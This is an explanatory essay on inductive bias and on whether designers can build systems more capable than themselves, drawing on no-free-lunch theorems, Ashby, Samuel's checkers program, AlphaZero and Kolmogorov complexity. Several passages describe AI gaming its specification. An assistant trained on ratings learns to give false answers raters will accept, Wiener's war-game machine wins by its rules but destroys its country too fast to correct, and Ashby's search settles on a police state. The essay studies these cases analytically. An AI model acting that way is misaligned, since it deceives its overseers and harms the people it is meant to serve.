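# Can designers give useful inductive biases to systems more capable than themselves?

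## What is an inductive bias, and why does every learner need one?

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a program is called a *learner*. It might receive photographs labelled with the names of the animals in them, and then have to name the animals in new photographs. Applying what it found in the old cases to new ones is called *generalisation*. The examples alone never determine how to generalise, because many different rules fit any finite set of examples but give different answers for new cases. A learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well.

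The bias has to come from a *designer*, meaning whoever or whatever fixes the learner's structure, objective and training data. A designer can be a person, a team, biological evolution or another AI system. Designers who understand a task well can build some of that understanding into the learner. It is less clear what they can contribute when the learner will outperform them, as the program AlphaGo did when it beat one of the best human players of the board game Go.

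### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the need for a bias with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and the learner has to predict which kinds are tasty. Suppose the training data cover six kinds, all except the hot, bright ones, and none of the six was tasty. A *hypothesis* labels each of the eight kinds as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. The six labels in the training data eliminate all but four.

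| Hypothesis that fits all six labels | Hot, bright, not reeking | Hot, bright, reeking | Mistakes by a learner that predicts "never tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | no | no | 0 of 2 |
| Hot, bright bowls are tasty unless they reek | yes | no | 1 of 2 |
| Hot, bright bowls are tasty only if they reek | no | yes | 1 of 2 |
| All hot, bright bowls are tasty | yes | yes | 2 of 2 |

Most people would choose the top row, but the six labels support it no more than the other three. A learner that predicted differently would get the same scores in a different order, with all its predictions right under one hypothesis, half right under two, and none right under the last.

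The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot generalise at all. Such a learner keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data and labels each new case by a vote among them. In the oatmeal example, every vote is a two-two tie. More inputs and more labels do not help, because for each remaining hypothesis that labels an unseen case "yes", there is another that labels it "no" and agrees with the first on every other case. The learner can therefore only repeat the labels it has received.

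Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, generalised this counting into what is now called a *no-free-lunch theorem*. For yes/no labels, the theorem shows that every learner has an expected error rate of exactly one half on cases outside its training set, averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight. Loosely speaking, for any two learners, as many labellings favour one as favour the other. This holds even when one learner uses cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several candidate learners on held-back data and keeping the best, and the other uses "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst.

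The result depends on how one counts mistakes. In a companion paper, Wolpert (1995) showed that some learners beat others on average under squared error. If a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a learner that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while one that predicts either 0 or 1 averages 0.5. But predicting 0.5 still gives no information about which label is right.

### The reply that our world is structured

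Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on earlier critics, make the usual objection that weighting all labellings equally amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones. Learning is impossible by definition under that assumption, and they hold that Wolpert never justified it. They still accept a weaker result that needs no averaging. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another learner does well.

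Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) report in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets compress well, whereas almost all possible datasets do not. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so patterned data have low complexity and random data have high complexity. Among all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) can be compressed by k or more bits, which for k = 20 is about one in half a million. Weighting all strings equally therefore puts almost all the weight on data without patterns.

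Goldblum and colleagues then looked for a matching preference for simplicity in neural networks. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, arranged the columns like pixels, and gave them to networks built for images. The networks generalised well although the tables had no spatial structure. In their tests, the language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences as they grew more complex. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple ten-symbol sequences far more often than complex ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can serve many fields, and that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in arguments about how to build models.

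Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answered an earlier version of this reply. He denies advocating equal weights for all problems. He argues that a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it faces, and that showing this distribution to be uneven does not identify which learner suits it. Preferring short programs assumes a particular distribution.

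It is also hard to say what counts as simple. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, shows that the description lengths of any finite set of hypotheses can be put in any order by choosing a suitable programming language. Switching languages changes each length by at most a constant, so enough data will override the choice, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the simplicity comes from people, who decide what to measure, how to classify it and what to include in a dataset. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), learning also requires a "meta-inductive bias" that neither experience nor evolution can teach.

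Much of this dispute arises because the two sides ask different questions. Wolpert asks how much one can justify without assumptions, and the answer is very little. Goldblum and colleagues ask whether assumptions that work in one field tend to work in others, and their experiments suggest that they often do. The second question matters more to a designer, and its answer is encouraging because it means a useful bias need not contain detailed knowledge of the task.

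A broad preference for simplicity can still select the wrong hypothesis. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) gives a small example with two inputs, x₀ and x₁, each equal to 1 or −1. The true rule is their product. If the training data leave out the case where both are −1, the formula x₀ + x₁ − 1 fits all the data. On the missing case, the product is 1 but the formula gives −3. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) embedded problems of this type in 15 inputs and trained transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, on them. The transformers settled close to the formula of lowest degree, which for the example above is x₀ + x₁ − 1.

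Nobody built that preference into the transformers or chose its limits. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), a transformer whose inputs could take more than two values converged on a degree-four solution even though a linear one was available. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a transformer that learned to check whether all its input bits were 1, although the last five bits never varied in training and the lowest-degree rule would have ignored them. The paper's explanation is that checking every bit is the easier computation for a transformer. So a learner always has some bias, whether or not its designer knows what it is.

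### Where a bias can sit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called *weights*. Training starts with initial weights, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the weights step by step to reduce the gap. A bias can enter at any point in this process.

A network's architecture is its fixed wiring. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a filter that detects edges in one corner also detects them in the others without further examples.

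The objective is the quantity that training reduces. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of fitting a curve with many powers of x while adding a penalty to the objective that grows with the power. If the data points lie on a straight line, training with this penalty produces the straight line, even though countless wavy curves also pass through every point.

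The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights. Both the optimiser and the initial weights can affect which solution a program learns when several fit the data. Suppose a program predicts w₁a + w₂b and is given a single example, in which a and b are both 1 and the answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, moves both weights equally here, so from (0, 0) it arrives at (1, 1). An optimiser that adjusts only the first weight until the error disappears arrives at (2, 0). On a new case with a = 1 and b = 0, the first program predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. If gradient descent starts from (3, 0) instead, it arrives at (2.5, −0.5) and the program predicts 2.5. Goldblum and colleagues, however, attribute most of the good generalisation of large networks to architecture and comparatively little to the optimiser.

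Training data can carry an inductive bias too. For example, adding a mirror image of every photograph teaches an animal classifier that left and right do not matter. This fits poorly with the machine learning definition used in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020), which defines inductive bias as anything *other than* the data that influences the conclusion. The conflict is mostly about what to count as data, because material that a designer adds in advance acts as a bias on whatever the system learns afterwards.

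Wherever it sits, a bias can be hard or soft. A hard bias removes hypotheses from consideration. A soft one, in Wilson's account, leaves every hypothesis available and ranks some above others. The clearest form of a soft bias is a *prior*, a probability distribution over hypotheses that the learner holds before it sees the data. Wilson uses a standard bound to show what a prior does. If P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, n is the number of independent examples and error runs from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

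error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 6 percentage points for a hypothesis with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and about 19 points for one with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. More examples would shrink either margin, but a hypothesis with prior probability zero has an infinite margin however many examples there are.

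The bound also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it meets in use. The oatmeal learner faces an extreme form of it, since every bowl left to judge is hot and bright. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that any guarantee in this situation needs assumptions that connect the region the learner has observed to the region where it will be tested.

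### Three ways to supply a bias

A designer can write a bias explicitly into the architecture or the objective. To do this, the designer must have the relevant concept and express it in code. For example, the convolutional filter exists because somebody recognised that objects look much the same wherever they appear in a picture.

Designers need to know less to convey a bias through examples than to specify it directly. A designer who adds mirrored photographs to the training data has to know that a mirrored cat is still a cat, but doesn't need a theory of symmetry. Meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that new ones become easier, can also convey biases that nobody could easily write down.

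The designer can also build many learners and keep those that perform best, perhaps without understanding why they do. Even with many candidates, the winner's error on the test can be close to its true error. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, the two will differ by less than 3.4 percentage points with more than 99% probability. Wolpert's comparison with anti-cross-validation shows that this method also rests on an assumption about the world, though he remarks that no scientist disputes it. The practical weakness is that selection needs a test that ranks the candidates correctly on cases like those that matter later.

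### When the learner will outperform the designer

Each of these methods relies on the designer having a concept, a stock of good examples or a reliable test. A designer who is worse at the task than the finished system may lack all three.

Hard biases are the most vulnerable to a designer's mistakes. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warned that a learner with a fixed language for describing concepts cannot learn a concept that the language cannot express. Muhlstein makes the same point in terms of probability, arguing that a learner that gives some hypotheses zero probability can never discover that it was a mistake to exclude them. The less the designer knows compared with what the learner could find out, the more likely such a mistake becomes. Soft biases are safer. Wilson cites experiments in which networks with only a preference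 for symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the data were only roughly symmetrical.

The way people learn may also be the wrong model for machines. Griffiths argues that people need strong biases because they live short lives, have only one brain each, and cannot copy what they know into another person's brain. Machines do not share these limits. GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which he compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. A bias that helps a child learn from a few examples may be of little use to a system with that much data, or may hold it back.

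All of this concerns prediction, where errors eventually become visible. If a bias leads a system to expect rain and the day stays dry, further training can reduce the error. Biases that shape a system's aims lack this correction. For example, people might train an assistant by rating its answers. "Give true answers" and "give answers that the raters will accept" fit the ratings equally well as long as the raters can recognise a false answer. The two aims can lead to different answers on questions that the raters cannot judge, and a system more capable than its raters will meet many of those. This is the same problem as in the oatmeal example, except that here nobody can check the answers. The evidence that real data are simple does not settle which aim the system will learn, because it does not imply that the designer's intended aim is the simplest one that fits the ratings. Better prediction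 could even make the problem worse, since a system that predicts well can also predict which false answers its raters will accept.

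## Can a designer build something more capable than itself?

The problem of giving good biases to a more capable system arises only if designers can build one. An old argument holds that they cannot, because a machine can do only what its maker put into it. If so, the designer's knowledge would limit the machine's performance.

### What the maker put in

Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, gave the argument its best-known form in 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

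Alan Turing gave two replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One was that machines often surprised him, because people do not immediately see every consequence of a fact they learn. This shows that designers can fail to foresee what a machine will do, but it is weak evidence of the machine's skill, since faulty machines are surprising too. His stronger reply was a proposal to build a simple "child" machine and teach it, so that its abilities would depend on its education as well as on its maker. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine.

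By 1960, a program had learned to play checkers better than the man who programmed it. It scored positions on a fixed list of factors and looked back over past games to find which weighting of those factors went with winning. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used this example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) to reject the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it.

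That man, Arthur Samuel of IBM, published a refutation in the same year. He insisted that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's intentions or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Yet Samuel had reported in 1959 that his program learned to play a better game than he could.

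Samuel and Wiener used "put in" differently. Samuel counted everything that follows from what the programmer wrote, whether or not the programmer could have worked it out. Wiener counted only what the programmer knew. Both can be right about the checkers program, but only Wiener's meaning bears on whether a designer's knowledge limits a machine's skill. Even Lovelace's wording allows a machine to find something its designer doesn't know, since a person who has forgotten a lock's combination still knows how to order a machine to try every combination until the lock opens.

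Samuel's point is stronger when applied to a machine's aims, but it isn't very reassuring. Wiener imagined a learning machine that trains for nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under those rules but destroys the country. The machine's aim would have come from its programmers, as Samuel said, but it would not be the one they intended. Wiener warned that such machines might act too fast for anyone to correct the mistake.

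### Ashby's selection amplifier

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early theorist of self-regulating machines, had already worked out how a designer's knowledge might not limit what the designer can build. His two papers on the subject are in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* of his collected writings.

The earlier paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), considers a designer who builds his own rules of thumb into a chess machine. The rules save time because the machine skips moves that the designer thinks are bad. But they act as a hard bias, so if the designer is a mediocre player, the machine also skips some of the best moves because they look bad to him. Ashby proposed adding a random source that suggests ways of playing the designer would never have considered, and letting the machine keep whatever leads to wins. The editor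 of the collection says that the machine's true designer is then the human designer together with the environment that sends it information.

The engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information. He was right that random numbers contain nothing about chess, but Ashby's machine gets its information about which strategies are good from the results of its games. The random source only keeps the designer's prejudices from excluding good moves from the trials. A systematic list of all possible strategies would do the same job, slower or faster depending on its order. A game that can end in a win, a loss or a draw supplies at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so a machine that learns only from results needs a great many games.

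Ashby generalised the idea in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). A critic might object that a device can select only what its designer made it select. Ashby compared this objection to a medieval engineer's claim that no machine can deliver more work than a man puts into it. But a factory stoker gets far more energy from burning coal than he uses to lift it into the furnace, without violating the conservation of energy.

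Ashby thought that selection could work in the same way, and that solving a problem always means selecting the right answer from the possible ones. Producing possibilities is easy. He calculated that the left and right turns of colliding air molecules, read as a binary code, produce a given 13-symbol equation more than 100,000 times a second in every cubic centimetre of air. Doodling the equation doesn't make a child a mathematician, because the child would just as readily doodle a false one, and the skill lies in rejecting the false ones.

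A *selection amplifier* is a device that selects from a larger range of possibilities than its designer did in building it. Ashby measured selection in bits, where picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits. In his example, a man needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits.

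This example shows that no law of conservation applies to selection, so logic alone cannot support the critic's argument. But it proves less than it seems to, because the secretary is not a better judge of plumbers than her employer and can find the number only because somebody else compiled the directory. The count in bits also depends on which set of alternatives one counts, as Ashby stressed.

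Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, is a better illustration because nobody had compiled a directory for it. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components that affected one another, and it was built to keep four needles steady at their central positions. Whenever the needles failed to settle there, the machine kept changing its internal settings until they did. Ashby specified this test, but he took the about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without knowing in detail which of them would work.

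Ashby also proved a general version, in which a system is coupled to a tester that stays at rest only when a chosen condition holds in the system, and otherwise keeps disturbing it at random. If the system and tester together ever come to rest, the condition must hold. The theorem doesn't specify how long this will take, and Ashby devoted the second half of his paper to that problem. If a solution has 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Testing one per second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹⁰ years, and testing a million every microsecond would make practically no difference. If each component could be tested separately, there would be only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second.

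A search of any size needs some reason to try certain possibilities before others. Ashby listed several reasons a designer might rely on. Small changes to a design often have small effects, so testing some designs gives information about similar ones. A problem may split into parts that barely affect one another. Solutions to similar earlier problems may show where new ones are likely to be. In one small example, Ashby found that a searcher who knows nothing about where the solutions lie needs about 3.6 trials to find one, while a searcher who knows they cluster in certain areas needs about 2.4.

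These are all inductive biases, although Ashby did not use the term. The amplifier therefore still needs a bias from its designer, but that bias can be far less specific than the answer. An aircraft designer who knows only that lift usually changes smoothly with wing shape can start a search that finds a wing nobody had imagined.

In the same design, a mistake about aims would enter through the conditions the designer sets. Ashby's example of a social problem was to find an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. His machine would reject any arrangement that failed these conditions and could settle on any that met them, including a police state. A more powerful search is more likely to find an arrangement that meets the conditions, but it does not add any that the designer forgot.

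### Programs that outplay their programmers

Samuel's checkers program fits Ashby's description fairly closely. Samuel gave it the rules, a way to look several moves ahead, and a list of 38 features of a position that might matter, such as control of the centre. The program scored positions with 16 of these features at a time, adjusted their weights as it played against a copy of itself, and replaced unhelpful features with others from the list. It became a better player than Samuel after 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

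Samuel's program could not invent a feature missing from the list. Wiener noticed a related weakness in the endgame, where the program played clumsily because it applied the same strategy throughout the game. Samuel's knowledge still limited which concepts the program had, though no longer how well it weighed them.

Chess took longer. According to *Chess and Informatics*, the chess master David Levy bet $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, though the match included a computer's first win over a master. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5.

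Nobody on the Deep Blue team could have beaten Kasparov. *Building Something Smarter* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses this to argue that people can make something better than themselves without paradox. If the programmers had stored a move they thought good for every position, the program would have played no better than they did, and there are far too many positions to store anyway. Instead, they programmed it to search for good moves. To do that, they had to know the rules, what counts as winning, and roughly what makes a position promising, but not the good moves themselves.

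Designers who build a machine more capable than themselves lose the ability to predict exactly what it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A less capable designer therefore cannot know a superhuman program's moves in advance, but may still be confident that it will win. Yudkowsky, in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares this to being driven to the airport in a strange city, where the passenger can predict the destination without being able to predict any of the turns.

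A reader of the Arbital page objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations on paper, and suggests that the machine is therefore only faster. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years to reproduce three minutes. Since nobody could finish this work within a lifetime, the ability to predict the machine's moves this way has little practical use.

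Speed doesn't explain the next step either. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games and no list of features. It combined a neural network, which estimated who was winning and which moves were worth considering, with a search that used those estimates to look ahead. Looking ahead usually produced better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to better match the moves found by the search and the results of the games, which improved later searches.

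The program started by playing at random. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it made much better use of each position.

AlphaZero needed far more practice than human players do. It trained on 44 million games of chess against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Its designers still had to choose the network, the search and the learning procedure, and the rules of chess supplied an exact test of victory. But AlphaZero did not need the designers' knowledge of chess strategy. Systems that start from human examples can also surpass the people who provided them, though for different reasons.

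### A limit from information theory

A modern version of Lovelace's argument replaces "what the maker put in" with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A program that runs without any input cannot print a string much more complex than the program. The proof takes one step. If a program p prints a string x, then p is itself one of the programs that print x, so the shortest of them cannot be longer than p. In symbols,

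K(x) ≤ |p| + c,

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, |p| is the length of p in bits, and c is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language.

Now let x be the code of a new AI system and p the older system that wrote it. Without outside data, the new system can be at most slightly more complex than the old one. Repeating the process hardly helps, because anyone who has the first system can reproduce its millionth successor by running it and stopping at the right generation. One million takes about 20 bits to write down, so a million generations add roughly 20 bits of complexity.

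In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepts all this. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth, and then prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, it is no more complex than the program. But he rejects the assumption that a system must become more complex to become more capable. Random noise has the highest complexity of all, and adding a million random digits to a program would make it more complex without making it better at anything.

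Chess shows how little the bound restricts skill. A competent student could write a short program that plays perfectly by following every legal line of play to its end and then working backwards to find the best move. Such a program could print a complete table of perfect moves, so the table has very low Kolmogorov complexity and the bound does not rule out a perfect player. The only obstacle is running time, since no existing computer could finish the calculation.

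AlphaZero is a real example of the same point. Suppose its designers had fixed the order of every operation and taken all its random numbers from a standard generator, which turns one short starting number into a long sequence. The training program and that starting number would then have completely determined the trained network. Despite its millions of weights, the network would be scarcely more complex than the two together. Yet training takes it from random play to superb chess.

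Complexity does limit what a program can do on one kind of problem, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running. A solver that answers correctly for every program up to a certain size must itself be at least about that complex. Yudkowsky points out that this is only an upper limit on what a solver can do, and that real solvers would fall far short of it. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the problem for all machines with 50. Adding complexity would not necessarily help, because most complex programs solve nothing.

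Another reply, from *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, is that similar reasoning would wrongly rule out evolution, or a child who learns while its brain grows. Defenders of the argument could answer that both receive information from outside, but so does almost every AI system. GPT-3, for example, learned from far more text than its designers could have read.

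Some abilities depend more on outside information than others. Yudkowsky argues that looking at the stars is a good way to find out where you are, but a poor way to learn mathematics that you could not have worked out with your eyes closed. Perfect chess play can likewise be worked out from the rules. But a program with no data about our world cannot work out facts that distinguish our world from other possible ones, such as the melting point of a new alloy.

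What particular people want is a fact of this second kind. A closed system could become excellent at chess by thinking, but it could not deduce its designers' wishes if nothing in its code or data reflected them. So the information-theoretic argument has some force for values, though little for skill. The designers need not write their wishes down, since a system could learn about them from what people say and do. But evidence about people's wishes does not give a system a reason to act on them, and the system could use it just to predict people.

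### What computation adds

If AlphaZero's training added almost no Kolmogorov complexity, some other quantity must distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from a program close to the shortest possible. A deep string contains the results of a long calculation that nobody knows how to shorten.

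| String | Length of the shortest program | Time that program needs | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very short | Short | Low |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Short, since it only copies them out | Low |
| The perfect move in each of a million chess positions, taken in a standard order | Short, since the rules and an exhaustive search are enough | Far beyond any computer, unless a shortcut exists | Very high, unless a shortcut exists |

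Depth, as a measure of complexity, can increase slowly but not quickly. Bennett calls this limit the slow growth law. Sterile nutrient in a bottle does not suddenly turn into bacteria, although life did arise over geological time. But a single bacterium can quickly fill the bottle with descendants, because they are only slightly more complex than it is.

This partly supports the old intuition that one cannot get a great deal from very little. A deep result requires a lot of computation, but the designer does not have to supply the equivalent in knowledge. DeepMind generated AlphaZero's training games with 5,000 specialised processors, which correspond to the coal in Ashby's analogy.

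Logical depth has a drawback as a measure of ability. It assigns a high value to any long calculation, including a pointless one whose results no learner could use. Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore asked how much a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. They consider all the probabilistic models that can run within a given time limit and look for the one that minimises

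(length of the model in bits) + (bits needed to encode the data with the model's help).

For the best model, the first term is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure such a learner can find. The second term measures what remains unpredictable to that learner.

Epiplexity differs from Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a pseudorandom generator expands a short key into a long sequence of digits, so the sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity. But a learner with limited time cannot recover the key, and the whole sequence looks like noise to it, so the sequence's epiplexity is close to zero. Records of expert chess games also have low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program generated them, but the same learner can find patterns in them that help it predict the next move.

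On this measure, computation can create new information. A learner too slow to derive good chess strategy from the rules may still learn it from games played by a faster process. Finzi and colleagues also argue that the resulting model can be more complex than the process that generated its data. A learner without time to run that process has to find other regularities that predict the results, and describing those can take more bits than describing the process.

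This gives a precise sense in which more can come out of a machine than its maker put in. A dataset's value under the measure depends on the learner's time limit and the kinds of model considered. The measure also does not show whether the structure in the data is what a designer wants learned. For example, records of cheating can contain as much learnable structure as records of honest play.

### Doubts about general intelligence

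Several writers accept that programs can excel at narrow tasks such as checkers and chess but doubt that people can build a mind superior to their own. In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls making something greater than its maker "up-creation". He agrees that evolution has done this but doubts that human minds can. He argues that a frog could not invent a mind greater than its own, and that a chimpanzee probably could not either. In his view, people assume they are above the threshold needed for up-creation merely because they can imagine a greater mind.

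Frogs cannot write programs at all, so their failure to write a superhuman one is weak evidence that humans, who can write programs, would also fail. Kelly also discounts Deep Blue's victory, arguing that Kasparov lost his nerve after a move he took to be human. That might explain the result of one match, but not why later programs beat every human player.

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet denied that intelligence is a single quantity that a designer could increase at will. Citing the no-free-lunch theorem, he argued that any intelligence is specialised for certain problems, and that human intelligence suits human bodies and societies. He added that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. In his view, inventions come from civilisation, which accumulates tools and knowledge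 over generations, and a single brain contributes little.

The theorem gives this argument limited support because it concerns an average over all conceivable problems. A system could outperform its designers on nearly all the problems people want solved without contradicting the theorem. Chollet's point about civilisation is stronger, and it means that AlphaZero should be compared with more than a lone programmer, who could not have made it without computers, textbooks or colleagues. AlphaZero's designer was a team with access to decades of other people's work. That makes the achievement harder to credit to any one person, but AlphaZero also plays better than civilisation as a whole had learned to play without machines.

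Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, answered Chollet in a blog post in December 2017. He agreed that high intelligence is not enough for great influence, citing William James Sidis, a prodigy whose life turned out sadly. Chollet had described science as advancing at a roughly steady rate despite ever greater resources, but Barak held that it has been accelerating because it improves its own tools. Physics makes better computers possible, for example, and computers then help physicists. He expected this cycle to matter more than any attempt to simulate a genius. The two disagree partly because scientific progress has no accepted unit, and counting papers, discoveries or practical effects can give different curves.

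In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the writer Ted Chiang's best example of self-improvement is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Suppose someone writes a compiler that produces very efficient code but runs slowly. If it compiles itself, the new version will do the same job faster. The improvement ends after that one round, because compiling the new version again will produce the same output.

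Chiang is right that the ability to rewrite oneself does not guarantee continued improvement. His compiler stops improving because its task is to preserve what a program does, and it gets no feedback that could lead it to do anything different. AlphaZero does get such feedback, because each round of games changes which moves it considers good, though its improvement also slows eventually. The compiler example doesn't settle whether AI systems can keep improving the design of AI systems, because that depends on what feedback they get and how quickly the gains run out.

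Systems built since these essays appeared contradict the strongest forms of the doubt. The general-purpose language models of late 2026 write software, solve research-level problems in mathematics and answer specialist questions in more fields than any one of their builders has mastered. If Kelly's threshold exists, teams of engineers with computers and a large body of written knowledge are above it, at least for many tasks. Chollet's claim that ability is always ability at something still stands, and it is a good reason to name the task when calling a system more capable than its designer.

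The kind of task matters because Ashby's method needs a test of success. A chess program learns the result of every game automatically, and a proof checker can verify some mathematics almost as easily. The social and economic problems that Ashby hoped to solve are harder to test, because nobody can run an economy 44 million times to find out which policies work best.

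## Must designers understand the abstractions they build in?

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess and left it to work out what makes a position good. "A good position" is an *abstraction*, a concept that groups many particular cases. "Edge", "noun phrase" and "honest answer" are other examples. A capable system needs many abstractions. If designers had to understand each one before a system could acquire it, their understanding would limit the system.

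### Calculators without arithmetic

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Artificial Addition*, imagines a world where people add by instinct and have no idea how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by typing in facts such as "seven plus six is thirteen" for numbers up to a hundred, so entering 200 plus 200 returns an error. People propose remedies such as storing more facts, letting machines learn from examples or from the Web, copying evolution, and waiting for computers as powerful as the brain. One person wants to train neural networks that will do arithmetic even though their creators never find out how.

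Each proposal is a way to avoid working out what addition is. A table of every pair from 0 to 100 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries and fails for any number above 100. Someone who understands carrying needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying the one to build a machine that adds numbers of any length. Yudkowsky concludes that when the basic problem is ignorance, clever ways around it fail.

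The neural network proposal has since worked. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a blog post from July 2023, praises the essay but concludes that it has aged badly, because language models came from the kind of approach it mocked. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky was writing about how to remove confusion, and that a language model that can add does not explain addition. This is a fair defence of part of the essay, but Yudkowsky also wrote that such ideas somehow never work, and that prediction was wrong. His complaint that the builders would remain ignorant was more accurate.

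### Engineering without a model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a stronger claim, first made in their 2022 book, that a machine with general human intelligence is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, explains the book's reasoning. On his account, Landgrebe and Smith argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and mind in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the original behaves. They argue that nobody can make such a model of the brain because it is a complex system.

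In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith add that faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run the models that people or training procedures supply. They also argue that learning from data cannot supply an adequate model, because human behaviour is not *ergodic*. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

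They illustrate the difference with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round, and almost every player's wealth shrinks towards zero. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic in much less regular ways than this gamble. If they are right, distribution shift is permanent, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

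The gamble can also be used against Landgrebe and Smith. The players' wealth keeps changing under a fixed rule, so a learner that watched enough rounds could estimate the two multipliers and their odds, then correctly predict that most players will lose. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems lack such regularity, so the example is too simple to carry over to them. The dispute therefore depends on how much of what produces human behaviour stays fixed, which they assume rather than measure.

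Rapaport objects to an earlier step, arguing that an AI system need not copy the brain's internal workings if it can get comparable results some other way. He says it doesn't need perfect predictions either, since human drivers manage without them and a self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents would be an improvement. He adds that even if all known kinds of mathematical model failed, another kind might succeed.

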